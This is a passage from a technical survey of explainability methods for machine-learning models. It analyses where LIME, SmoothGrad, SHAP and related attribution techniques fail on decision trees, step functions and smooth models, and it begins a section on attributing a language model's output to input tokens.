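3. It recodes each new input as ones and zeros. The entry $z_j$ is 1 if feature j falls in the same bin as it does for x, and 0 otherwise.
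4. It gives each new input the weight $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where m is the number of features that fall in a different bin from x's, and ν is a setting called the bandwidth or kernel width.
5. It fits a weighted linear model that predicts the outputs of f from the entries $z_j$, and reports the coefficients.

Each coefficient applies to a condition such as "income is between 40 and 60", and a positive coefficient means that meeting the condition raises the output.

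Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any bounded model, the coefficients settle down as the number of samples grows, and they give a formula for the values they approach. The proof leaves out a small penalty on large coefficients that the software applies, but with 5,000 samples and the usual bandwidths the penalty makes almost no difference. Their formula is equivalent to a difference between two weighted averages:

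$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

LIME's coefficient for feature j is the weighted average output of the samples that share x's bin for that feature, minus the weighted average output of those that don't. When the bandwidth is very large, all weights approach 1 and both averages become unweighted. The formula depends on x only through its bins, so any two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different outputs.

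### Two applicants with one explanation

Suppose the bins for the loan rule have edges at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 for income and at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the debt ratio. Two applicants each have an income of 45, but one has a debt ratio of 0.29 and the other has 0.31. The bank approves the first and refuses the second, although both fall in the third income bin and the second debt bin.

Half of all samples have an income of at least 40. Every sample in the first debt bin has a debt ratio below 0.3, as do half of those in the second bin if they spread symmetrically around its middle, so 3/8 of all samples have a debt ratio below 0.3. In the large-bandwidth limit, the income coefficient is the approval rate in the applicants' income bin, 3/8, minus the average rate in the other three, 1/8, which gives 0.25. The debt coefficient is the approval rate in the applicants' debt bin, 1/4, minus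 the rate outside it, 1/6, which gives about 0.08.

| Income | Debt ratio | Decision | Income coefficient | Debt coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.19 | Approved | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 45 | 0.29 | Approved | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 45 | 0.31 | Refused | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 70 | 0.70 | Refused | 0.25 | −0.25 |

LIME's explanation for the refused applicant with a debt ratio of 0.31 shows both income and debt counting in favor of approval. The applicant was actually refused because the debt ratio was about 0.01 too high, which a counterfactual explanation would report. The applicants at 0.19 and 0.29 get very different debt coefficients even though the model treats them identically. The explanation changes at 0.2 because LIME has a border there, although the model does not, and it stays the same across 0.3, where the model's decision changes.

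A smaller bandwidth can't separate the two applicants, because LIME measures distance in bins and both applicants fall in the same bins. At the default bandwidth, both get coefficients of 0.26 and 0.09. Finer bins would help only if an edge happened to fall between 0.29 and 0.31, since LIME places edges according to the data and doesn't take the model's splits into account.

The surrogate's poor fit gives some warning that its explanation may be unreliable. The surrogate predicts 0.44 for both applicants, although the true outputs are 1 and 0. Over all samples, it explains under 9 percent of the variance in the decisions.

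### Artifacts on trees

The last row of the table shows a different problem. With a debt ratio of 0.70, no income is high enough for approval, yet income gets the same 0.25 as before. Garreau and von Luxburg found this effect when they analyzed CART trees, the standard kind of decision tree. Each region of such a tree is a box. LIME's coefficients for a sum of functions are the sums of its coefficients for each function, so it is enough to study a function that equals 1 inside one box A and 0 elsewhere.

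Take a box small enough to fit inside one cell of LIME's grid. Garreau and von Luxburg show that if x shares the box's bin for feature j, then feature j gets a positive coefficient proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,A)}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where d(x, A) is the number of features for which x and the box lie in different bins. If x doesn't share the bin, the coefficient is negative. For most inputs far from the box, both kinds are small, which is right because the function is flat there. But an input that lines up with the box along one feature can get a large coefficient for that feature at any ordinary distance. They demonstrated this with a tree fitted to a single bump on a square. Two inputs far from the bump, but in the same column of the grid, received nearly as large a coefficient for the first feature as an input close to it.

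They call the behavior undesirable and expect it to be less visible when there are many features, because an input then rarely lines up with a box. They also suggest measuring distance with the features' actual values. A defender of LIME could reply that the coefficient of 0.25 correctly measures how much an income of 70 favors approval among applicants in general. This is reasonable, but it means the explanation is no longer local.

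### Coefficients that vanish or change sign

LIME can fail even on models without jumps. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a feature's coefficient is its slope multiplied by the mean of the input's bin minus the average mean of the other bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the input's bin has a mean of 2.5 and the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the input falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0, and the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 for any slope. In their experiment on a linear model with ten features, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

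The bandwidth cancels out of the formula for linear models, but for other models it can matter a great deal. On a model of wine quality, Garreau and von Luxburg found coefficients that changed sign as they varied the bandwidth. A small invented case shows how this happens. Let there be two features with four bins each, and suppose that being in x's bin for the first feature raises the output by 1 if the second feature is also in x's bin, and lowers it by 0.5 otherwise. Samples in each of the other three bins for the second feature have the relative weight $w = \exp(-1/2\nu^2)$, so

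$$\beta_1 = \frac{1 - 1.5\,w}{1 + 3w}$$

This is positive for bandwidths below ν ≈ 1.11 and negative for those above. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth for d features as $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$, which is 1.22 here, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as $0.75\sqrt{d}$, or 1.06. The two versions therefore give this feature small values of opposite sign, −0.02 and +0.01, and a user who looks only at the sign would not know they are small.

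*Beyond Linear Surrogates* also argues that the default is too wide to be truly local. The weights support this. A sample that differs from x in every feature still gets 51 percent of the weight of a sample in x's own cell under the first formula, and 41 percent under the second, regardless of the number of features.

### Averaging gradients under noise

One could instead drop the bins and smooth the model directly. The method *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages gradients over n noisy copies of the input,

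$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i)$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise. Its purpose was to clean up maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier, since the gradients of a network can fluctuate sharply from one point to the next. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), its inventors got the sharpest maps with noise of about 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values.

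On the loan rule, the noisy copies land on both sides of the border, but the gradient is zero at each one. The average gradient is therefore zero for any amount of noise and any number of copies.

A linear fit to the outputs at the same points does detect the jump. Take one feature and a step from 0 to 1 at a distance d above the input, and draw samples a from a Gaussian with standard deviation s around the input. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a, which works out as

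$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))}{s^2} = \frac{1}{s}\int_{d/s}^{\infty} u\,\varphi(u)\,du = \frac{\varphi(d/s)}{s}$$

where φ is the standard normal density. The table gives the slope for d = 0.2, along with two measures of how well the line fits.

| Noise scale s | Samples beyond the jump | SmoothGrad | Slope of linear fit | Variance explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003% | 0 | 0.003 | 0.06% | 0.006 |
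| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0 | 0.54 | 13% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0 | 1.21 | 44% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0 | 0.48 | 62% | 0.30 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, but the largest slope is about 450 times the smallest. The slope peaks when the noise scale equals the distance to the jump, which the analyst doesn't know before studying the model. So the linear fit gives a nonzero slope where the tree's gradient is zero, but whether the feature looks irrelevant or important depends on the scale the analyst chooses.

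### What the equivalence theorem requires

This table seems to contradict a published theorem. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features that draws Gaussian samples and uses neither bins nor weights. It states that, with the same noise, both methods have the expected value $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$, where Σ is the noise covariance matrix. For one feature, this is the slope computed above. The theorem is stated for any function f, smooth or not.

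Its proof relies on Stein's lemma, which relates the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of that variable to the function's average derivative. The version in the paper's appendix requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A step function meets these conditions because its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump. But Hansen (2017), in *A comment on Stein's unbiased risk estimate for reduced rank estimators*, uses such a step as a counterexample. The lemma needs a stronger property, absolute continuity along almost every line parallel to an axis, which means that integrating the derivative along the line gives the function's change. Trees lack this property, which is also why completeness fails for ordinary Integrated Gradients on them.

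*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) extends Stein's lemma to functions with isolated jumps by adding a term for each jump, equal to its size times φ(d/s)/s. For the step, the average derivative is zero, so the slope comes entirely from the jump term. In general, C-LIME therefore equals SmoothGrad plus the jump terms.

Agarwal and colleagues also derive a limit on how fast the explanations can change between nearby inputs, proportional to the model's largest gradient. This limit does not hold for a step. A step's gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the limit would be zero and C-LIME would have to give every input the same explanation. But with s fixed at 0.2, C-LIME's slope rises from 1.21 at a distance of 0.2 from the jump to 1.99 at the jump.

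The equivalence holds for ordinary neural networks, whose outputs are continuous, and Agarwal and colleagues tested only such networks. The two methods agreed closely after about 100 samples on data from simulated points, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. SmoothGrad also helps on a function that is steep but continuous. For the steep logistic curve from the first section, the plain gradient at 0.7 was a misleading 0.0023. With a noise scale of 0.1, SmoothGrad has an expected value of about 0.64, because some of the noisy copies land on the slope. If the curve is replaced with a true step, the expected value is zero.

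### Choosing and reporting a neighborhood

A good defense of the linear fit is that its slope is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the average of f over the noise around x. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that such estimates are unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but biased for that of the original. The smoothed model is the right one to describe if someone wants to know how approval rates vary across applicants within 0.2 of a given debt ratio. LIME's coefficient of 0.25 for income is also correct as an average, since approval is 25 percentage points more common in the 40-to-60 bin than in the other three, but it is a mistake to read it as the reason for one applicant's result.

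The defense works only if the analyst reports the neighborhood, including how the samples spread within it, and the quality of the fit. These settings vary a lot in practice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) runs LIME with 200 Gaussian samples per input and a kernel width of 0.1, far narrower than the software's default. If we drew 200 samples around our one-feature input with a noise scale of 0.05, more than 99 percent of runs would have no samples beyond the jump at 0.2, and the explanation in those runs would be exactly zero.

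*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what happens when the width is too large or too small. If it is very large, LIME fits the surrogate to the whole model. If it is very small, only samples in the input's own cell affect the fit, so the surrogate is constant. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the right width is still under discussion and is hard to specify when the model's shape is unknown. It recommends a small width for highly non-linear models, so that a linear surrogate can fit.

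That advice suits a curve, which looks straighter the closer one gets, but a tree looks flat up close. The first row of the noise table has by far the smallest typical error, 0.006, because almost every sample has the output 0 and a horizontal line fits nearly perfectly. An analyst who chose the scale with the smallest error would therefore choose the least informative explanation. The share of variance explained reveals this problem because it compares the line's fit with that of a constant. However, it keeps rising with the scale, so choosing the scale by this measure would always favor the widest neighborhood.

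The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes OptiLIME, which looks for the kernel width with the best trade-off between a faithful fit and stable explanations. On a tree, a stable explanation can still be uninformative, because a surrogate fitted only to a flat region gives every feature zero weight each time. Whether OptiLIME avoids this depends on how it measures faithfulness.

### Surrogates with splits and regions

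The other possibility is to replace LIME's linear surrogate with a non-linear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tests one called HF-LIME at six kernel widths, ranging from 0.1 to the default or higher. On average, its error in imitating the model was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's. For a random forest on diabetes data at the narrowest width, the error was 0.009, compared with 0.072 for LIME. These comparisons hold the width fixed, so they don't reward an empty neighborhood, but they measure only imitation and don't test whether the surrogate identifies the features that matter.

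*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) argues that a surrogate must be simple but also able to follow the model's local decision boundary, and uses a tree-like surrogate for this reason. The survey lists older variants that use trees or rules, such as LIMEtree and LORE. A tree suits the loan rule because two splits can reproduce the rule exactly. But the tree must be fitted to the raw values, since one fitted to LIME's ones and zeros would still treat ratios of 0.29 and 0.31 as the same input and predict one half for both.

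Regional methods divide the inputs into regions where the model behaves in one way, then give a simple explanation for each region. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) tests one such method, R-LOCO, on a model that adds features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is at most zero, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. The task was to identify the two features in use at a given input. LIME's choices were right 53 percent of the time, about the same as the 50 percent for a global ranking that ignores the input. R-LOCO reached 97 percent. On a harder model with interacting features, R-LOCO scored 67 percent and LIME 44 percent. LIME's samples cover both sides of the switch, so a steep but continuous switch would cause much the same errors. The jump is therefore probably not the main cause of LIME's low scores here.

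R-LOCO measures how much worse the prediction gets when each feature is left out, and groups inputs with similar losses. Under the loan rule, with applicants spread evenly over the grid, the squared change in output for an approved applicant is 0.25 without income and 0.39 without debt. For an applicant refused only because of debt, it is 0 without income and 0.14 without debt. These results clearly separate the two groups, and the second correctly identifies debt as the reason for refusal. But R-LOCO then assigns an input to the group whose members have the smallest total distance from it. With both features rescaled to the same range and distances added feature by feature, the refused applicant at 0.31 is assigned to the approved group, so the two applicants again share an explanation.

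A tree can draw sharper borders between regions. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) use a tree to divide the inputs into regions where the model is nearly additive, so each feature's effect barely depends on the others. They prove that three common attribution methods agree when a model is additive. On six real datasets, the regions could increase agreement for random forests and boosted trees.

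The loan rule needs only one split to become additive within each region. If the tree splits at an income of 40, both of our applicants fall in the upper region, where only debt matters. Compared with that region's approval rate of 3/8, debt gets +0.625 for the applicant at 0.29 and −0.375 for the one at 0.31, so their explanations now differ in the right direction. But a split at a debt ratio of 0.3 also makes the model additive within each region. Income then gets the approved applicant's whole score, and the refused applicant gets zero for both features, because everyone in that region is refused. Those zeros are uninformative unless the explanation also includes the region, which is why Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting the tree together with the scores.

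## Shapley scores on a four-row table

Gradients fail on the loan rule because it is flat almost everywhere, and LIME can give misleading explanations because the rule's jump can fall inside a bin. Shapley scores use neither a slope nor a neighborhood around the input, so they can help test whether a lack of smoothness is what makes these explanations fail. They give zero to the only feature that matters on a four-row table, and they do the same on a polynomial, which is smooth.

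### From games to features

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A game assigns a value v(S) to every set S of players. Imagine the players joining one at a time, each receiving the increase in value that their arrival causes. The Shapley value averages a player's receipts over all orders of arrival. If F is the set of all players, player i gets

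$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two players there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

SHAP, a tool introduced in 2017, popularized Shapley scores for explaining models. Its players are the features of an input x, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others vary. The marginal version draws the other features from the data regardless of the fixed values, while the conditional version draws them only from inputs that agree with x on S. The two versions coincide when the features are independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that when the features are dependent, only the marginal version is guaranteed to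 give zero to a feature the model ignores. In the conditional version, such a feature can get a nonzero score because it carries information about a feature the model uses.

In both versions the scores add up to the output minus the average output, which is completeness with the average as the reference. Computing the scores exactly requires going through $2^n$ sets for n features, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general. Two features give only four sets, which is few enough to compute the scores by hand.

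### Zero for the feature that decides

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. α can be any number except zero.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), whose output is 1. The output is 1 exactly when feature 1 is 1, regardless of the value of feature 2. Feature 1 by itself is therefore the only abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output.

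For the SHAP scores, let all four rows be equally likely. The features are then independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree. The four averages are

- v(∅) = 1 − α, over all four rows
- v({1}) = 1, over the last two rows
- v({2}) = 1 + α, over the second and fourth rows
- v({1, 2}) = 1, from the last row alone

and the scores follow:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[1-(1-\alpha)\big]+\tfrac12\big[1-(1+\alpha)\big]=\tfrac{\alpha}{2}-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}=0$$

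$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(1+\alpha)-(1-\alpha)\big]+\tfrac12\big[1-1\big]=\alpha$$

With α = 1, the outputs are −5, 3, 1 and 1. If nothing is known about feature 2, learning that feature 1 equals 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 1. If feature 2 is already known to be 1, learning that feature 1 equals 1 lowers the expected output from 2 to 1. These two effects cancel, so feature 1 has a Shapley score of 0 and all the credit goes to feature 2.

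If the first two outputs are 1 + a and 1 + b, the scores are −(a + 3b)/8 for feature 1 and (b − a)/8 for feature 2. Feature 1 scores exactly zero only when a = −3b, which would be a coincidence. A wrong ranking needs no such coincidence, because feature 2 gets the larger absolute score whenever a and b have opposite signs and a is further from zero. If a and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered at zero, this happens in a quarter of all such tables.

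*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that its counterexamples come from a restricted set of classifiers by pointing out how many counterexamples there are. But a large number of counterexamples doesn't tell us how often a practitioner will encounter one. The one-quarter figure does measure frequency, but only for toy tables.

A different objection is that the table treats class labels as numbers. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also prove results for Boolean classifiers, whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1. One of their models has four features and returns 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it returns 0, and the first three features alone guarantee this. Yet feature 4 has the largest score, 11/64 or about 0.17, while each of the others gets about −0.12. The same happens in larger versions of the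 model.

### The same fault on smooth functions

A four-row table has no slopes at all, so one might still blame its jumps. Létoffé and colleagues remove them in stages. They start with a regression model on a square that has infinitely many output values but still jumps. Then they give a continuous one, defined for feature values between 0 and 2. For positive α, their formula rearranges to

$$\rho(x_1,x_2)=1+(x_1-1)\,s(x_1,x_2)$$

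where s is 1 when both features are below 1, and 1 + 4α when only feature 1 is above 1. It is 1 + 28α(x₂ − 1) when only feature 2 is above 1, and 1 + 4α(2 − x₂) when both are. The pieces meet at their borders. The function is also Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output never changes faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. Researchers often want this property because it limits how much a tiny disturbance can alter a prediction.

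As before, the output at (1, 1) is 1, and holding feature 1 at 1 guarantees it. Averaging the model over the square gives the same four values of v as the table, so the scores are again 0 and α.

For differentiable models, Létoffé and colleagues only sketch an argument. They replace the function in a thin strip around each kink with polynomials that match its values and derivatives at the edges, and choose polynomials that leave the averages unchanged. This gives models with any finite number of derivatives. A single polynomial on the same square settles the infinitely differentiable case:

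$$p(x_1,x_2)=x_1+3\alpha\,(x_1-1)^2\big(1-6(x_2-1)^2\big)$$

Since $(x-1)^2$ averages one third between 0 and 2, the overall average is 1 + α(1 − 2) = 1 − α. With feature 2 held at 1 the average is 1 + α, and with feature 1 held at 1 the output is always 1. These are the same averages as in the table, so SHAP again gives 0 to feature 1 and α to feature 2. The gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 0), which correctly identifies feature 1. SHAP needs no derivative, yet it fails on a function where the derivative works well, so making a model smoother can't fix the failure in the table.

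### Averages or guarantees

A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores measure how each feature moves the average output, and that nobody claimed they would identify the features that suffice for a prediction. The survey on combinatorial optimization also distinguishes methods that look for a sufficient subset from methods that score every feature.

This defense is correct about the arithmetic. In the Boolean example, the model returns 1 in three of eight cases when feature 4 is 1 and never when it is 0, so a positive score for feature 4 is correct as an average. The zero in the four-row table is also a correct average. To see what it averages, one can compute Shapley scores with each row separately as the baseline and then average them.

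| Baseline row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2α | 4α |
| (0, 1) | −2α | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | α |

Feature 1 has an effect when the input is compared with either row in which feature 1 differs, but the average hides this. The scores also depend on how common each row is. If feature 2 equals 1 in 80 percent of inputs instead of half, and the features stay independent, the scores for the same model and input become −0.6α and 0.4α, so feature 1 now ranks first.

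The reply therefore defends SHAP only for users who read the scores as averages over a stated population, and many don't. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial analysis that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The table shows why that inference is unsafe. Amoukou and Brunel question the averaging itself, because some subsets of features predict poorly and including them adds noise to a feature's importance.

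Anyone who wants guarantees can keep Shapley's formula and change the game v that it is applied to. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each choice of v has its own Shapley values, and surveys "corrected SHAP scores" meant to avoid the known flaws. As a simple illustration, let v(S) be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the table, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the Boolean example, the first three features score one third each and feature 4 scores 0.

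A milder change is to average an indicator of whether the output stays the same. This repairs the table's scores, which become one half and 0, but it can't repair the Boolean example. There the indicator is the negation of the output, and Létoffé and colleagues prove that negating a Boolean classifier only reverses the signs of its scores. Even where the change works, it doesn't make anything smoother, because the indicator is itself a step function.

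### Why a complete attribution can be no better than a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result. Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The user might be a rejected applicant deciding whether to raise or lower that feature, or an auditor checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. In each case, the user must choose between two candidate behaviors, such as rising and falling, after seeing only the attribution.

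The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but don't prove one.

The baseline, which can be one reference input or a whole dataset, must also put some weight outside the δ-neighborhood. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that follow either behavior near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

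Under these conditions, any rule for turning attributions into verdicts obeys

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being correct on any model with the first behavior, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being correct on any model with the second. A coin toss gives one half for each, which already reaches the limit.

The proof uses pairs of models that differ in the way the user cares about but receive the same attribution. In a one-feature example, the feature's present value is 0, the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.2. One model rises with slope 1 up to 0.2 and then falls with slope −5.25. Another falls with slope −1 up to 0.2 and then with slope −7.25. Both are continuous and piecewise linear, return 0 at the present value, and average −1 over the baseline. By completeness, the attribution is 0 − (−1) =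 1 for both. A user who takes a positive score to mean that raising the feature will raise the output is right about the first model and wrong about the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can adjust the outer slope in this way to combine any behavior near x with any attribution value. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since the constructed model can depend on just one of them. The same method works for trees if one adjusts the height of a distant leaf instead of a slope.

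This is a worst-case result, and attributions might do better on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset, using small networks for five tabular datasets and convolutional networks for three image datasets. They compared each attribution with the model's actual behavior when a feature changed by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing by much on images. They suggest that networks trained on small tables may be simple enough for a slope to be informative.

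### What extra structure helps

If the user knows that the model is linear, attributions recover its behavior. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients when the question concerns a small enough change, because gradients don't depend on a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues state this with one step size for all differentiable models, but that is too strong because the safe step size depends on the model's curvature.

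A Lipschitz limit doesn't rescue complete and linear attributions, since the constructed models can satisfy one too. It does make a cruder approach reliable, which is to run the model at n random points in the neighborhood and see whether the output changes. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of size ε, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

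$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. But an applicant who wants to know about income alone can run the model with a few other incomes.

### Two trees that compute the same function

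TreeSHAP runs in polynomial time and comes in two variants. The interventional variant estimates marginal scores with a background dataset, and its software documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background inputs. The path-dependent variant needs no background data. When it reaches a split on a feature outside S, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training data that went down it.

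*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the path-dependent scores can depend on how a tree is arranged. Its example model has two features between −1 and 1. The model returns 2.03 if feature 2 is negative. If feature 2 is positive, it returns 1 when feature 1 is negative and 2 when feature 1 is positive. The features are strongly dependent: 33 percent of the data have both features negative, 27 percent have only feature 1 negative, 39 percent have both positive, and 1 percent have only feature 2 negative.

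One tree computes this function by splitting on feature 2 first, and another by splitting on feature 1 first. A training algorithm could easily produce either, because their first splits leave almost the same variance. For an input with feature 1 negative and feature 2 positive, the output is 1, compared with an average output of 1.74.

| Scores | First split | v({1}) | v({2}) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
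|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | Feature 2 | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent | Feature 1 | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal | Either | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |

For 27 percent of the data, the two trees disagree about which feature has the larger effect. In the first tree, v({1}) is the marginal average but v({2}) is the conditional one, because fixing feature 2 at the top restricts the data that reach the split below. In the second tree it is the other way round. The trees disagree because the path-dependent variant mixes the two definitions of SHAP, and the order of the splits determines the mixture. The disagreement would not arise if the features were independent, but more training data won't remove it.

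Marginal scores depend only on the function, but they are no smoother than the tree. Filom and colleagues prove that both kinds of score are constant within each cell of the grid formed by extending every split of the tree across the whole input space. The scores can jump at any grid line, even where the prediction doesn't change. In the example, when feature 2 is negative and feature 1 crosses zero from below, the output stays at 2.03, but the marginal scores go from −0.195 and 0.485 to 0.135 and 0.155.

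On the loan rule, the jumps are useful. With applicants spread evenly over the grid from the previous section, marginal SHAP gives the approved applicant with an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 0.29 scores of 0.34 for income and 0.47 for debt. The refused applicant, with the same income and a debt ratio of 0.31, gets 0.09 and −0.28. The negative score correctly identifies debt as the reason for the refusal, whereas LIME gave both applicants the same explanation. But an applicant with an income of 70 and a debt ratio of 0.70 also gets 0.09 and −0.28, because the scores don't measure distance to the border.

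### Ranking features without linearity

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, ask whether Shapley scores at least rank a tree's features well. Researchers usually test a ranking by adding features from the top down, which should raise the predicted value quickly, and by adding them from the bottom up, which should keep it low. These are the insertion and deletion metrics. Li and colleagues argue that doing well on both is close to finding a set S that maximizes

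$$\tfrac12\big(v(S)-v(F\setminus S)\big)$$

They prove that for more than three features, any attribution linear in v will be unable to tell, for some pairs of feature sets, which set does better on this objective with more accuracy than chance. This is because the attribution compresses the values of all the subsets into one number per feature. With ten features, it reduces 1,024 values to ten. They also show that a Shapley ranking results from first replacing v with its best linear approximation over subsets, which makes it related to LIME's surrogate.

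Their alternative brings gradients back to trees. Let each feature i join the set independently with probability $z_i$, and let $\bar v(z)$ be the expected value of v. This is a polynomial in z, however jagged the tree is in its inputs. For the four-row table its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial z_1}=\alpha(1-2z_2),\qquad \frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial z_2}=2\alpha(1-z_1)$$

Averaging the partial derivatives of $\bar v$ along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the SHAP scores, 0 and α. In general, Shapley scores are Integrated Gradients applied to $\bar v$, with all features absent at the baseline and all present at the end.

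TreeGrad-Ranker instead starts with every probability at one half, maximizes the objective by gradient ascent, and scores each feature by its average gradient during the ascent. Its scores satisfy every axiom that characterizes this family except linearity. Li and colleagues tested it on nine datasets, with 200 inputs for each tree. The abstract reports significantly better results on both metrics, but the results section describes a clear advantage on insertion and only competitive performance on deletion. Li and colleagues also found that Linear TreeShap, a fast algorithm for path-dependent scores, accumulates rounding errors on deep trees that are up to $10^{15}$ times larger than those of their own version.

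TreeGrad-Ranker doesn't help with the four-row table. With only two features, the gradient of its objective is the same at every z and equals the Shapley score, so the method also gives 0 to feature 1 and α to feature 2. It is designed to find features that raise the predicted value, but feature 1 matters because it keeps that value fixed. Li and colleagues also use path-dependent averages, because marginal averages rely on combinations of values unlike the data. TreeGrad-Ranker therefore gives the same conflicting rankings as TreeSHAP for the two trees of Filom and colleagues. The insertion and deletion metrics use the same averages, so they can't reveal the conflict.

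## Attributing a language model's answer to its input tokens

Unlike a decision tree's output, a language model's output changes smoothly with its input token embeddings. But a user can supply only the embeddings of real tokens (roughly 128,000 in the Llama 3 models), while a gradient describes how the output changes in the space immediately around them.

### The first-order estimate of a word swap

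Let e(a) be the embedding of token a, and let z be the raw score, or logit, that the model gives to a possible next token. If token b replaces token a at position t, the first-order estimate of the change in z is

$$z(b)-z(a)\;\approx\;\nabla_{x_t} z\cdot\big(e(b)-e(a)\big)$$

This estimate takes very little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient at every position, and one dot product then gives the estimate for any swap. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed an example at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass. At that forward-pass speed, running the model on all 128,000 replacements at a single position, one after another, would take almost two and a half hours.

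An attribution needs one score per token, and a common choice is the length of the gradient at that token's position. Liu and colleagues show that this length, multiplied by ε, is the largest first-order change in the logit that any step of length ε from the token's embedding can cause. The step that causes this change points along the gradient, and there is usually no token in that direction. For a swap to a real token, the estimate is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line to the new token, so at 80 degrees only 17 percent of the maximum remains. Two tokens with equal scores can therefore differ greatly in how much any available replacement would change the logit, even if the function is linear.

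A language model's output usually isn't linear over the distance between two token embeddings. That distance is fixed, so an analyst can't make it small enough for the derivative to be reliable.

### Between "apples" and "bananas"

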